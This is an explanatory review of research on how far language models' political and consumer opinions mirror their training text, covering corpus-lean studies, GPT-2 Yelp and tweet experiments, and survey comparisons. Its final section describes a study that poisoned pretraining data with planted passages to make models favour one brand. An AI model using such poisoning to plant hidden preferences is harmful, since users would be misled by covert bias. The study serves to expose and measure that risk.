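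They first sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, counting non-political text as neutral. About 95% of pretraining documents were neutral. In the pretraining corpora, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the example conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 3 into an assistant, left-leaning documents were 6.3 times as common, though only 2.6% of the conversations leaned either way.

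These ratios depend on the classifier. On human-labelled news articles, it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Mistakes on neutral documents could distort the ratio in either direction. In OLMo 3's main corpus, for instance, if the classifier mislabelled 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of all the documents labelled left-leaning.

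Ceron and colleagues tried to confirm the imbalance by checking which news sites the politically leaning documents came from. Of the documents from 94 popular American outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the makeup of the list explains much of this result.

They then measured support for eight policies, including environmental protection, restrictive migration policy and an expanded welfare state. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each document supported or opposed each policy. The score for a corpus, from −1 to 1, was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two.

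The researchers scored the models on 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare, from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each statement had six wordings, and each wording was used with twelve sets of instructions. The researchers sampled 30 answers for each combination at temperature 1, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They again averaged the answers on each policy to get a score between −1 and 1. Repeating the question this way reduces the chance that a single wording decides the result.

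The table shows the correlation between the scores of each model and its training text across the eight policies.

| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Main pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Later pretraining corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning on examples | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
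| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons involve versions of OLMo 3. Averaging within each model family first gives 0.82. The Pythia result is not significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restricting migration, while documents in its corpus leaned slightly against restriction.

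The correlation was already high in OLMo 3's base model, which suggests that its political leanings were largely in place before post-training. The correlation rose from about 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning, but the intervals are too wide for that increase to mean much.

### What a correlation of 0.88 leaves open

With only eight policies, a high correlation mostly shows that the model's answers favour the same policies as its corpus. The next table gives the share of documents in RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's corpus, that favour each policy, counting only documents that took a side on it. The last column shows results for an invented model that always gives the majority view.

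| Policy | RefinedWeb documents in favour | Invented model's answers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 79% | 100% |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 76% | 100% |
| Expanded welfare state | 68% | 100% |
| Open foreign policy | 61% | 100% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 46% | 0% |
| Law and order | 43% | 0% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 29% | 0% |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 26% | 0% |

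The correlation between the two columns is 0.91, higher than for the real Falcon 2, even though the invented model has collapsed completely. On migration, 46% of the documents are in favour, but none of the model's answers are. The total variation distance between corpus and model, averaged over the eight policies, is 0.32, so about a third of the answers would have to change to match the documents. A model could therefore have a correlation of 0.88 after learning which side is more common and little else about the proportions.

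The similarity also doesn't establish which corpus the model learned from. The political scores of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.93 or more, so Falcon 2 would probably match the other corpora nearly as well as its own. The similarity might come from web text in general, or from attitudes that appear in almost any large collection of English writing.

The measurements also came from language models. On 200 documents with human labels, GPT-5.4 mini's precision ranged from 69% on law and order to 86% on migration. Random errors would usually weaken a correlation. But if GPT-5.4 mini has similar political leanings to the models under study, it might label ambiguous documents in a way that brings the two sets of scores closer together.

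Ceron and colleagues caution that their correlations don't show that changing the training text would change the model's views by a corresponding amount. Testing that requires training models on different text, as researchers have done with the writing of opposed groups.

### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models' opinions with those in their training text and those of the public. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, an earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the ruling. The researchers searched five corpora for documents about each case and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5. They then sampled 30 answers per case from each of eight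 assistants.

Across the 32 cases, two OLMo assistants correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training corpus. Most of the models did not correlate significantly with the public's answers. This suggests a model can reflect its training text without matching the public.

The OLMo results are the most informative because only those two models were trained on exactly the corpus that Xu and colleagues measured. Even for these models, a correlation of about 0.6 means that differences in the corpus account for only about a third to two-fifths of the variation in their answers. The answers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the three corpora they were compared with. The researchers suggest that text in other languages may have shaped its answers.

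Similar corpora are a problem here too. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training text is not public. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open approximation of its training text, and at 0.48 with the opinions of Democrats in the survey. The difference was not statistically significant, so this test can't establish whether the model was closer to RedPajama or to the Democrats' opinions.

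Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the models under study. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human reader's, which is reasonable agreement, but its own bias could still have affected the result. The researchers also averaged the ratings for each case before comparing them with the models. An average of 3 could mean that every document is neutral, or that half strongly support the ruling and half strongly oppose it, and a poll would need to distinguish these cases.

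## A test with known answers: restaurant reviews and star ratings

Studies of political opinion have to rely on someone's judgment of what each document supports. Feldman and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using Yelp restaurant reviews, which come with ratings from one to five stars.

The researchers used 1,795,036 reviews of American-style restaurants and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They fine-tuned 48 copies of the model, each of which took two to three hours on a single graphics card. They trained some on numbers alone, some on reviews followed by star ratings, and some on reviews and ratings after removing every review that contained the phrase "vegetarian options". GPT-2 was already small and old by 2022, so current models may not share all its faults.

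### Ratings without reviews

In the numbers-only test, each line of training text gave a review's stars and how many users had voted it useful, funny or cool. With 6,000 lines, the model garbled some of its output, and its numbers had a correlation of only 0.36 with the real ones. With 50,000 lines, the garbling stopped and the correlation rose to 0.96, and with 100,000 it reached 0.99. Most of the vote counts are zero, so a high correlation mainly means the model has learned how common each of the five star ratings is.

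A model can learn the form of its training text without learning much of the meaning, though Feldman and colleagues also took correct formatting as a sign that a model had learned the content. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to predict people's replies on social media. For English, the overlap in wording with the real replies rose from 0.065 to 0.095 on a standard scale, while the similarity in meaning hardly changed.

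### Reviews with ratings

Feldman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50,000 restaurant reviews, each followed by its star rating. They gave it the prompt "review:" 10,000 times and discarded outputs that ran too long to reach a rating, which left 9,228 reviews. The distribution of star ratings in these reviews had a 99.6% correlation with the real distribution. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was 47.9%, and the model gave four stars most often, whereas real reviewers most often give five. Part of the improvement may be because the fine-tuned model's ratings were easier to count. The original GPT-2 needed a different prompt and sometimes rated restaurants out of ten, so the researchers had to convert its scores.

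They also used a separate program, Flair, to label each review positive or negative from its text. The overall averages in the last row can be calculated from their counts.

| | Real reviews | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of negative reviews | 33.8% | 24.9% | not reported |
| Average stars, negative reviews | 2.29 | 2.56 | 3.25 |
| Average stars, positive reviews | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.04 |
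| Average stars, all reviews | 3.71 | 3.98 | not reported |

Fine-tuning taught the model most of the association between a review's text and its rating. Real positive reviews have 2.15 more stars than negative ones. In the model's reviews, the gap was 0.79 stars before fine-tuning and 1.89 after.

The model reproduced the proportions less well, writing about a quarter fewer negative reviews than it should have. The gap is 8.8 percentage points, and with samples this large, chance would rarely produce one of more than about 1.3. The discarded reviews can't account for the whole gap either, because even if all 772 were negative, the negative share would rise only to 30.7%.

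The average rating was therefore too high by 0.26 stars. About 0.17 of this comes from the shortage of negative reviews and 0.10 from too many stars on the negative reviews. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* gives an example in which the true share is 50% and the model's is 52%. The wrong mix of people lowers the model's figure by 8 points, and wrong answers within each group raise it by 10. Correcting only the mix moves the estimate to 60%, further from the truth.

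A correlation can be as high as 99.6% even with errors of this size. Feldman and colleagues show the star shares only in a chart, but invented shares can illustrate the point.

| Stars | Real (invented) | Generated (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | 40% | 46% |

These columns also have a correlation of 99.6%, and their averages are 3.70 and 3.98 stars. But the share of one- and two-star reviews is 22% in the first column and 14% in the second, and the total variation distance between the columns is 0.10.

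The surplus of praise may come from GPT-2's original training, since the model leaned towards four stars before fine-tuning. *DACTYL* (2025) reports a similar surplus in an earlier collection, where about 40% of the AI-written Yelp reviews were positive, compared with 30% of the human ones.

### "No vegetarian options"

The fine-tuned model did much worse when the prompt mentioned something specific. Feldman and colleagues looked up real reviews containing "no vegetarian options" or one of three similar phrases. The table shows the combined counts.

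| Stars | "No" | "Some" | "Several" | "Many" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 52 |
| 4 | 7 | 33 | 31 | 98 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 27 | 103 |
| Total | 75 | 86 | 81 | 277 |
| Positive text | 21% | 80% | 78% | 76% |

Real reviews containing "no vegetarian options" average 2.4 stars, and about four-fifths of them are negative. When prompted with "No vegetarian options", however, the model wrote mostly positive reviews, most often with four stars, and its star distribution had a correlation of −63% with the real one. It also gave four stars most often when prompted with "Many vegetarian options", but there the error was small, because the real reviews include 103 with five stars and 98 with four.

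The model nearly matched the overall distribution of stars but not the distribution among reviews containing this phrase. The overall figures couldn't reveal the failure because the phrase is so rare. If the 75 reviews came from the full set of 1.8 million (Feldman and colleagues call their counts a sample), a random 50,000 would include about two of them.

Feldman and colleagues trained another model on equal numbers of reviews for each rating, and it still wrote far too many positive reviews for "No vegetarian options", so the excess of five-star reviews in the original training text wasn't the main cause. To get mostly one-star reviews, they had to write a prompt that called the food "crap" and both the staff and the whole place "terrible". They suggest that fewer kinds of prompt lead to negative reviews than to positive ones.

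The word "no" may be part of the problem. Feldman and colleagues recognise that language models handle negation badly, and much newer models still do. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had correctly answered the original question, they gave the same answer, such as "Madrid", to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that negation affects a model's internal processing even when it doesn't change the answer. If GPT-2 treated "No vegetarian options" much like "vegetarian options", its positive reviews would come from mishandling the prompt rather than from a wrong estimate of what diners think. The prompt that did produce one-star reviews contained no negation, which fits this explanation, but it was also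 far harsher.

Another possibility is that models learn overall proportions before they learn what those proportions depend on. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained small models on an artificial task in which each code had several possible answers and a second code determined which was correct. Within a few hundred training steps, the models learned the correct marginal distribution, giving all the possible answers equal probability. They then ignored the second code for up to thousands of steps before abruptly learning to use it. When Sahasrabudhe replaced a fifth of the correct answers with random ones from the same group, the models needed 16 times as much training. A phrase in a restaurant review is also an unreliable clue to the rating, so after a short round of fine-tuning a model might still reproduce only the overall distribution of ratings. Sahasrabudhe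 acknowledges that the link to language models is only an analogy.

Current models can show a milder form of the same failure. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) had two large models play 32 buyers and review 120 Amazon products. The models saw the text of real reviews but not the star ratings. Their ratings were distributed roughly like the real ones, but the products' simulated averages had a correlation of only 0.60 with their real averages. Differences between the real averages therefore account for only about 36% of the variation in the simulated ones. The simulated ratings were also too low, averaging 3.96 and 3.86 stars for the two models compared with 4.20 for the real reviews, so language models don't always err towards praise.

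Many studies would miss such failures. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* covers 27 studies that compared models with people. Of these, 23 compared overall distributions, and only five examined how different answers or characteristics go together.

### One model for each rating

To fix the problem, Feldman and colleagues trained five models, each on 50,000 reviews with the same star rating. They prompted every model with the "no", "some", "several" and "many" phrases, then compared the balance of positive and negative reviews in the generated text with the balance in real reviews of the same rating, and found a correlation of 99.97%.

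Sorting the training text by rating accounts for most of this agreement. Across the four phrases, the share of real reviews with positive text is 0% at one star, 2% at two, 41% at three, 92% at four and 97% at five. Five models that ignored the prompt and had learned nothing about vegetarian options could still reach a 99.7% correlation with the real shares. They would do so if the one- and two-star models wrote only negative reviews, the three-star model wrote equal numbers of positive and negative ones, and the four- and five-star models wrote only positive ones.

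The repair also leaves out what the single model got wrong, which is how the phrase affects the rating. For a given phrase, the share of positive reviews is:

P(positive | phrase) = Σ P(positive | stars, phrase) × P(stars | phrase)

The sum runs over the five ratings. The five models estimate the first factor. The second factor, the mix of ratings among reviews with that phrase, has to come from another source. Suppose the models reproduce the shares of 0%, 2%, 41%, 92% and 97% exactly. Combining them in the real mix for "no vegetarian options" gives 26% positive reviews, close to the true 21%. Combining them in equal parts gives 46%. An analyst who doesn't already know the real mix can't tell which weighting to use.

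In principle, one could estimate the mix from the five models by using Bayes' rule to combine the probability each gives the phrase with the overall share of each rating. Feldman and colleagues didn't do this, and the result would depend on the models getting the probability of a rare phrase right.

Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, got similar control from a single model by putting the rating before the review. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1.9 million Yelp reviews that began with labels such as "Review Stars: 5.0", then generated 100,000 reviews with the labels in their original proportions. Because the researchers set the mix of requested ratings themselves, it isn't evidence that the model learned the mix. They also trained a classifier on the generated reviews and tested it on real ones. Without added privacy protection, the classifier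 identified the correct rating 68.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for one trained on real reviews, so the generated text kept much of the link between wording and rating.

Training on one rating at a time didn't remove every difference in tone between generated and real reviews. In Feldman and colleagues' study, negative emotional words made up 1.46% of the generated one-star reviews, compared with 1.94% of real ones. The generated five-star reviews contained fewer positive and fewer negative emotional words than real ones, so the generated reviews may have been blander rather than simply kinder.

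### When the phrase is missing from the training text

To test a model on a phrase missing from its corpus, Feldman and colleagues removed every review containing "vegetarian options", trained five new models and gave them the same prompts. They then compared the share of positive text in generated three-star reviews with the share in 97 real three-star reviews containing the four phrases. As a baseline, they drew 1,000 small random samples of each size from those 97 reviews.

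The error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the positive and negative shares, so if both shares are off by 10 percentage points, the error is about 14%. The last column of the table shows the average error that chance alone would produce in an unbiased sample of each size.

| | Positive reviews | Reported error | Error from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, phrase included, 1,000 draws | 40.71% | 1.89% | about 1.8% |
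| Model, phrase removed, 1,000 draws | 37.58% | 3.88% | about 1.7% |
| 26 real reviews | 39.38% | 9.16% | about 9% |
| 18 real reviews | 40.55% | 11.78% | about 12% |
| 8 real reviews | 39.87% | 20.01% | about 19% |

The errors of the real samples are almost entirely noise. Any one sample of eight could be far off, but their average is close to the truth because random samples have no bias. The model without the phrase has little noise because it supplied 1,000 draws, and much of its error is bias. For a share estimated from M independent draws, the average squared error is:

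average squared error = variance of one draw / M + bias²

Only the first term shrinks with more draws. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* gives an example in which the true share is 45% and the model's is 50%. A standard 95% confidence interval contains the true share 81% of the time with 100 draws, but only 11% of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around 50%.

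Feldman and colleagues are right that a slightly biased model can beat eight real reviews, but this is a weak test of the model, since almost any estimate within a few points of the truth would beat so small a sample. About 200 real reviews, drawn at random from a large collection, would have had the same average error as the model trained without the phrase.

The true share of positive reviews is uncertain. Of the 97 reviews, 40 (41.2%) are positive, although the study gives 40.25%. If the 97 are treated as a sample of three-star reviews of this kind, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Both models' estimates fall well within that margin, so the test can't establish which model is more accurate.

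The test also doesn't establish that the models learned anything about vegetarian options. The models were already restricted to three-star reviews, and perhaps 40% of all three-star reviews have positive text, regardless of topic. Feldman and colleagues did not compare the results with that figure. Pooling the phrases also hides differences between them. A model that gave 41% for every phrase would match the pooled share, even though only 4 of the 17 three-star reviews with "no" are positive, compared with 8 of the 14 with "some".

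Removing one phrase doesn't remove a topic, either. Reviews could still mention vegetarian dishes or veggie burgers, and GPT-2 had already been trained on plenty of other web text before fine-tuning. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that models can still learn facts after some of the relevant text is removed. When its experiments removed text in which two related names appeared together, models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. Removing every mention of a name stopped the learning completely.

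How well a model extrapolates also depends on how the missing topic relates to the rest of its training text. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that fine-tuning on survey answers carried over to other topics only to the extent that the topics were related. A model can also extend opinions to subjects that its training text never raised. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics shifted its answers about criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste in the same direction. A real population may combine its opinions differently, and if its members wrote nothing about a topic, we can't check the model's guess against their text.

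## Training on the writing of opposed groups

A model's opinions can match its training text without coming from that text, because many large collections of web text lean the same way. A better test is to train copies of one model on the writing of different groups. If everything else is the same, a large difference between the copies must come from the text.

Such an experiment can succeed to different degrees. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans approve of a certain senator, and researchers train one model on each party's writing. The models get the direction right if the Democratic model gives approving answers more often, even if the rates are 30% and 25%. They get the ranking right if each model ranks the senator among other politicians as its party does. They get the percentages right only if 70% of the Democratic model's sampled answers and 20% of the Republican model's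 are approving.

### Three names for one virus

In their COVID-19 study, Feldman and colleagues trained each of three GPT-2 models on tweets that used a different name for the virus. They took "covid" as the general public's term and "sars-cov-2" as the scientific one, and chose "chinavirus" for its arguably racist connotations. The table shows what share of each model's 1,000 continuations of a prompt the labelling program counted as positive. Anthony Fauci was then the US government's best-known adviser on the pandemic.

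| | "chinavirus" | "covid" | "sars-cov-2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the training text | 14,950 | 7,015,582 | 25,768 |
| "Dr. Fauci is a": positive | 13.3% | 33.1% | 53.6% |
| "Donald Trump is a": positive | 44.4% | 28.4% | 27.1% |

The gaps are in the expected direction, and all but one are too large to be explained by sampling chance. The last two figures for Trump don't differ significantly.

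The "covid" corpus is 272 times as large as the "sars-cov-2" one and 469 times as large as the "chinavirus" one, so training on it could have changed the original GPT-2 far more. But size can't explain the gap of 40 percentage points on Fauci between the models trained on the two small corpora, which are similar in size. Having so little training text may well have made those two models less reliable, and Feldman and colleagues describe their output as noisy. In the later restaurant study, GPT-2 still garbled some of its output after training on 6,000 lines of text but no longer did so by 50,000. Both small corpora fall between these sizes.

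The study doesn't check the percentages against a poll or a count of real tweets, although "Dr. Fauci is a" appeared 427 times in the full collection. If the phrase was equally common throughout the collection, about 160 of those tweets were in the "covid" corpus, enough to estimate the true share to within about 7 percentage points. The other two corpora would have contained fewer than one such tweet each on average, so their models were mostly generalising from other tweets. Researchers could still have checked these models' percentages by labelling every tweet that mentioned Fauci.

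The labelling program also had no neutral category. A typical continuation from the "sars-cov-2" model described Fauci as a professor and physician who had published papers on the virus, and the program had to label this factual statement positive or negative. Some of the 54% may therefore reflect the dry style of scientific tweets more than approval of Fauci.

Feldman and colleagues also measured sentiment toward groups such as Americans, Hispanics and Chinese people in their three tweet models and in a larger GPT-2 trained on web text from before the pandemic. Sentiment was lower in the tweet models for every group. The pandemic may be one reason, but the models also differ in size, and tweets may be ruder than general web text.

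### Republican and Democratic tweets

In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one GPT-2 model on tweets by Republicans and another on tweets by Democrats, whose output can be compared with a survey. They started from about a million active American Twitter users and guessed each user's party from the politicians the user followed. Democrats had to follow at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, while Republicans had to follow at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. This gave 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans. The researchers used 4,759,441 tweets from each side, so the two models had equal amounts of text, unlike the COVID-19 models.

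Jiang and colleagues checked the models against the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters. In April 2020, 3,080 adults rated 16 people and 14 groups for the survey from 0 (unfavourable) to 100 (favourable). All the tweets dated from before the survey. For each person or group X, the researchers drew 1,000 continuations from each model at temperature 1. A classifier scored each continuation as −1, 0 or 1, and the researchers took the average as that party's attitude. They then checked whether the party whose model was more favourable to X was also the more favourable party in the survey.

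The researchers tried four prompts: "X", "X is", "X is a" and "X is the" (with "are" for plurals). The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across these prompts. They used the models without fine-tuning to represent both parties, so they began those models' prompts with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think".

| Method | Accuracy on the 30 items |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
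| Choosing the party that mentions X more often | 53% |
| Scoring real tweets that contain the full name | 87% |
| Scoring real tweets that contain the surname | 93% |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 72–77% |
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 83–93% |
| GPT-2 trained only on the tweets | 86–91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the tweets | 85–97% |

The fine-tuned models clearly learned which party likes whom. With the best prompt, their accuracy averaged 97.3% over five runs, and the only item they got wrong was "White people", whom Republicans rated at 77 and Democrats at 71. Most of the items are easy, because anyone who knows a politician's party can guess the answer. But the parties' ratings were less than 10 points apart on five items, including Fauci and Asian people, and the models got four of these right.

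The fine-tuned models had little advantage over reading the tweets directly. Scoring real tweets by surname got 28 of the 30 items right, including all five close ones, and missed only "illegal immigrants" and "big business". The models got about 29 right with "X is the", but that was the best of four prompts, and the researchers compared the prompts on the same 30 items used for the test. Averaged over all four prompts, the models' accuracy was 92.3%, slightly below that of scoring by surname.

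Copying partly explains the similarity. For the "X is the" prompt, 65% of the Republican model's outputs and 70% of the Democratic model's were copies of tweets in the training data. Training had made ten passes through the tweets. A model that copied its tweets at the right rates would still give a representative sample of them, but it would be more like a search engine than a way to ask new questions.

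### Right about the tweets, wrong about the voters

Jiang and colleagues also used the average scores to rank the 16 people. Each party's model ranked the other party's politicians low, as the survey respondents did. But both models placed Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination in 2020, near the top. In the survey, his average rating was only the eleventh highest among Democratic respondents and the eighth highest among Republican respondents.

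This error was already present in the training tweets. Scoring those tweets directly put Yang first among Democrats and third among Republicans, so the models had reproduced their text correctly. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to the bias of Twitter, where Yang was more popular than among voters at large.

The results for Fauci are harder to interpret. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero", at 10.4%. The Republican model's was "liar", at 3.0%, followed by "joke" at 2.7% and "hero" at 2.1%. In the survey, Democrats rated him at 67 and Republicans at 58, so the average Republican was mildly favourable. The Republican model's output was also less favourable than the Democratic model's, but its two most likely words suggest hostility. People who tweet about an official may feel more strongly than people who answer a survey question about him,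 so this could be another difference between writers and voters. The model could also be exaggerating the difference between the parties, which comparing only which party is more favourable can't detect.

Accuracy in the study depends only on which party's rating is higher, so the study does not test percentages. Each model's score runs from −1 to 1, while the survey's ratings run from 0 to 100. The result would have been the same whether the Republican model had rated Fauci at −0.9 or just below the Democratic model's score.

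### Both parties in one model

Separating the tweets by party was essential. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and prompted it to answer "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". Its accuracy was between 38% and 53%, depending on the prompt. This was lower than GPT-2's accuracy before fine-tuning, and lower than the accuracy of always answering "Democrats".

The researchers suspect that the two sides' feelings cancelled out. Another explanation is that people seldom begin a tweet with "As a Democrat, I think", so the training text rarely linked those words to either side's views. The model may have learned both sets of opinions without learning that this phrase selects one of them. In Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, a model did learn to tell unlabelled authors apart, but each article contained ten statements that revealed its author's type. A tweet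 contains much less information about its writer.

This result matters for large models because they train on the writing of many groups at once. Analysts can separate the groups' writing themselves by training a model on each group. If they instead prompt a general model, as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3, they rely on it to have learned to distinguish the groups. GPT-3's accuracy of up to 93% suggests that a bigger model trained on more varied text can do this fairly well, at least for famous American politicians.

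### How far an existing lean moves

A model's original training can limit how much new text changes it. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, further on six text collections of similar size. Reddit and news sites each supplied one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection.

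They measured the results with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that gives one score for economic questions and one for social questions, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" in the blank of "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 generated ten responses to each statement, and another program classified whether each response agreed with the statement.

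The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other changes were small. On economic questions, RoBERTa's average change was 0.90 points for news and 0.61 for Reddit, on a 20-point scale.

Feng and colleagues thought the models might need more text or more passes through it, so they tried both with RoBERTa. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat but never approached 10 or −10. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that extremely partisan models are hard to make. But these scores don't show whether the models had learned the right opinions, because left-leaning Reddit users wouldn't all score −10 either. Nobody gave the questionnaire to the people who wrote the text, so the right score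 is unknown.

In another test, Feng and colleagues split the text at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text, which fits the evidence that American politics had become more polarised. One exception was the RoBERTa model trained on right-leaning Reddit text, which moved left on economics. They speculate that it picked up anti-establishment feeling among the right.

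The changes extended beyond the questionnaire to hate speech detection. When the researchers trained the RoBERTa versions for that task, those previously trained on left-leaning text were one or two points better than those trained on right-leaning text at recognising hatred of Black people, and slightly worse at recognising hatred of white people. The study is good evidence, on several measures, of the direction in which text shifts a model, but it can't be used to test whether the model reproduces rankings or percentages found among the people who wrote the text.

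### Predicting a survey from the news

Few of these studies try to predict the share of people who give each answer. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) did so in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, using text that the respondents had read rather than written. They adapted separate BERT models to a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* and National Public Radio, with about 380 articles per outlet. They then compared the models with surveys from March to June 2020 in which Pew had asked people for their main news source.

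They rewrote each survey question as a sentence with a blank, such as "Requiring most businesses other than grocery stores and pharmacies to close is ___". They added up the adapted model's probabilities for "necessary" and its synonyms, then divided by the original BERT's probability for "necessary". This score measures how much the news had raised the probability of that answer. Across questions and audiences, the scores correlated at 0.46 with the shares of people who chose each answer. The correlation was 0.27 for the original BERT's probabilities and 0.24 for a much simpler model trained on the same news.

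Adapting BERT to the news therefore helped, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the survey answers. The correlation also combines differences between questions with differences between audiences. A model could do fairly well by learning that most people thought closures were necessary, which it could pick up from any outlet, without learning how CNN's audience differed from Fox's.

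Chu and colleagues then used regression to convert scores into predicted percentages, with an error of about 23.5 percentage points. Adding the audience's demographics and attention to the news reduced the error to 22.3 points. If these are root-mean-square errors, predicting the average share for every answer would have given an error of about 27 points. The regression used the surveys themselves to make the conversion, so the percentages didn't come from the language model alone.

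The method did worse on consumer confidence, where the correlation was 0.10 over 22 questions. It was 0.38 for questions about changes in the national economy, but −0.27 for questions about changes in respondents' own finances. This may be because the news covers the economy but not each respondent's finances. Chu and colleagues caution that they didn't measure whether the news caused anyone's opinions. People also choose news that suits the opinions they already have.

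### Larger models and a test written by a model

All the models discussed so far are small by current standards. The GPT-2 versions had 117 or 124 million parameters, and BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019. Graham and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1 shows that fine-tuning can still change the political views a much larger model expresses, but they trained it on chosen answers rather than a community's own writing.

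In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to turn comments from five political forums on Reddit, ranging from r/Liberal to r/AskThe_Donald, into questions paired with the answer that each forum would give. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 on each forum's open-ended answers, then tested the models on four-option multiple-choice questions.

On politics, the fine-tuned Llama chose the expected answer 60.2% of the time. The original Llama chose it 61.6% of the time when the prompt named the forum and asked for the answer its members would choose. GPT-3.5 chose it 58.8% of the time after fine-tuning and 51.2% of the time when the prompt named the forum instead. On topics absent from the fine-tuning, naming the forum worked about as well as fine-tuning for both models. Each forum had only about 23 to 30 test questions, so differences of a few points could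 be chance. The models may have learned what these forums are like from their original training, so the experiment gives little evidence that they learned it from the new text.

The expected answers are also uncertain. GPT-4o wrote them, and four people who checked 20 of the politics questions agreed with it only 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the forum. The researchers tried to post their questions on the forums, but moderators removed the posts and banned some of their accounts.

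He and colleagues drew 20 responses to each question and kept only the most common one, so even if every answer was correct, the study couldn't show whether a model reproduced the percentage of a community holding each opinion. A model that answered "A" 11 times out of 20 got the same result as one that answered "A" every time. The researchers acknowledge that a single answer per community hides the variety of opinions within it.

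### Planting a preference

Researchers can control the training text more tightly by writing the opinion themselves. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text with added passages favouring one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They tested three pairs of brands, using passages that gave new reasons for the same preference. They measured how often a model assigned such a passage a higher probability than the same passage with the brand names swapped.

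| Planted share of training text | Base model, 65 million parameters | Base model, 1.3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The models differ only in the planted passages, so this is clear evidence that text can cause a preference. Very little text was enough, especially in the larger model. Gu and colleagues' models learned invented biographies only when these made up a much larger share of the text, but memorising exact facts takes far more capacity than learning which brand to favour from a few dozen passages repeated many times.

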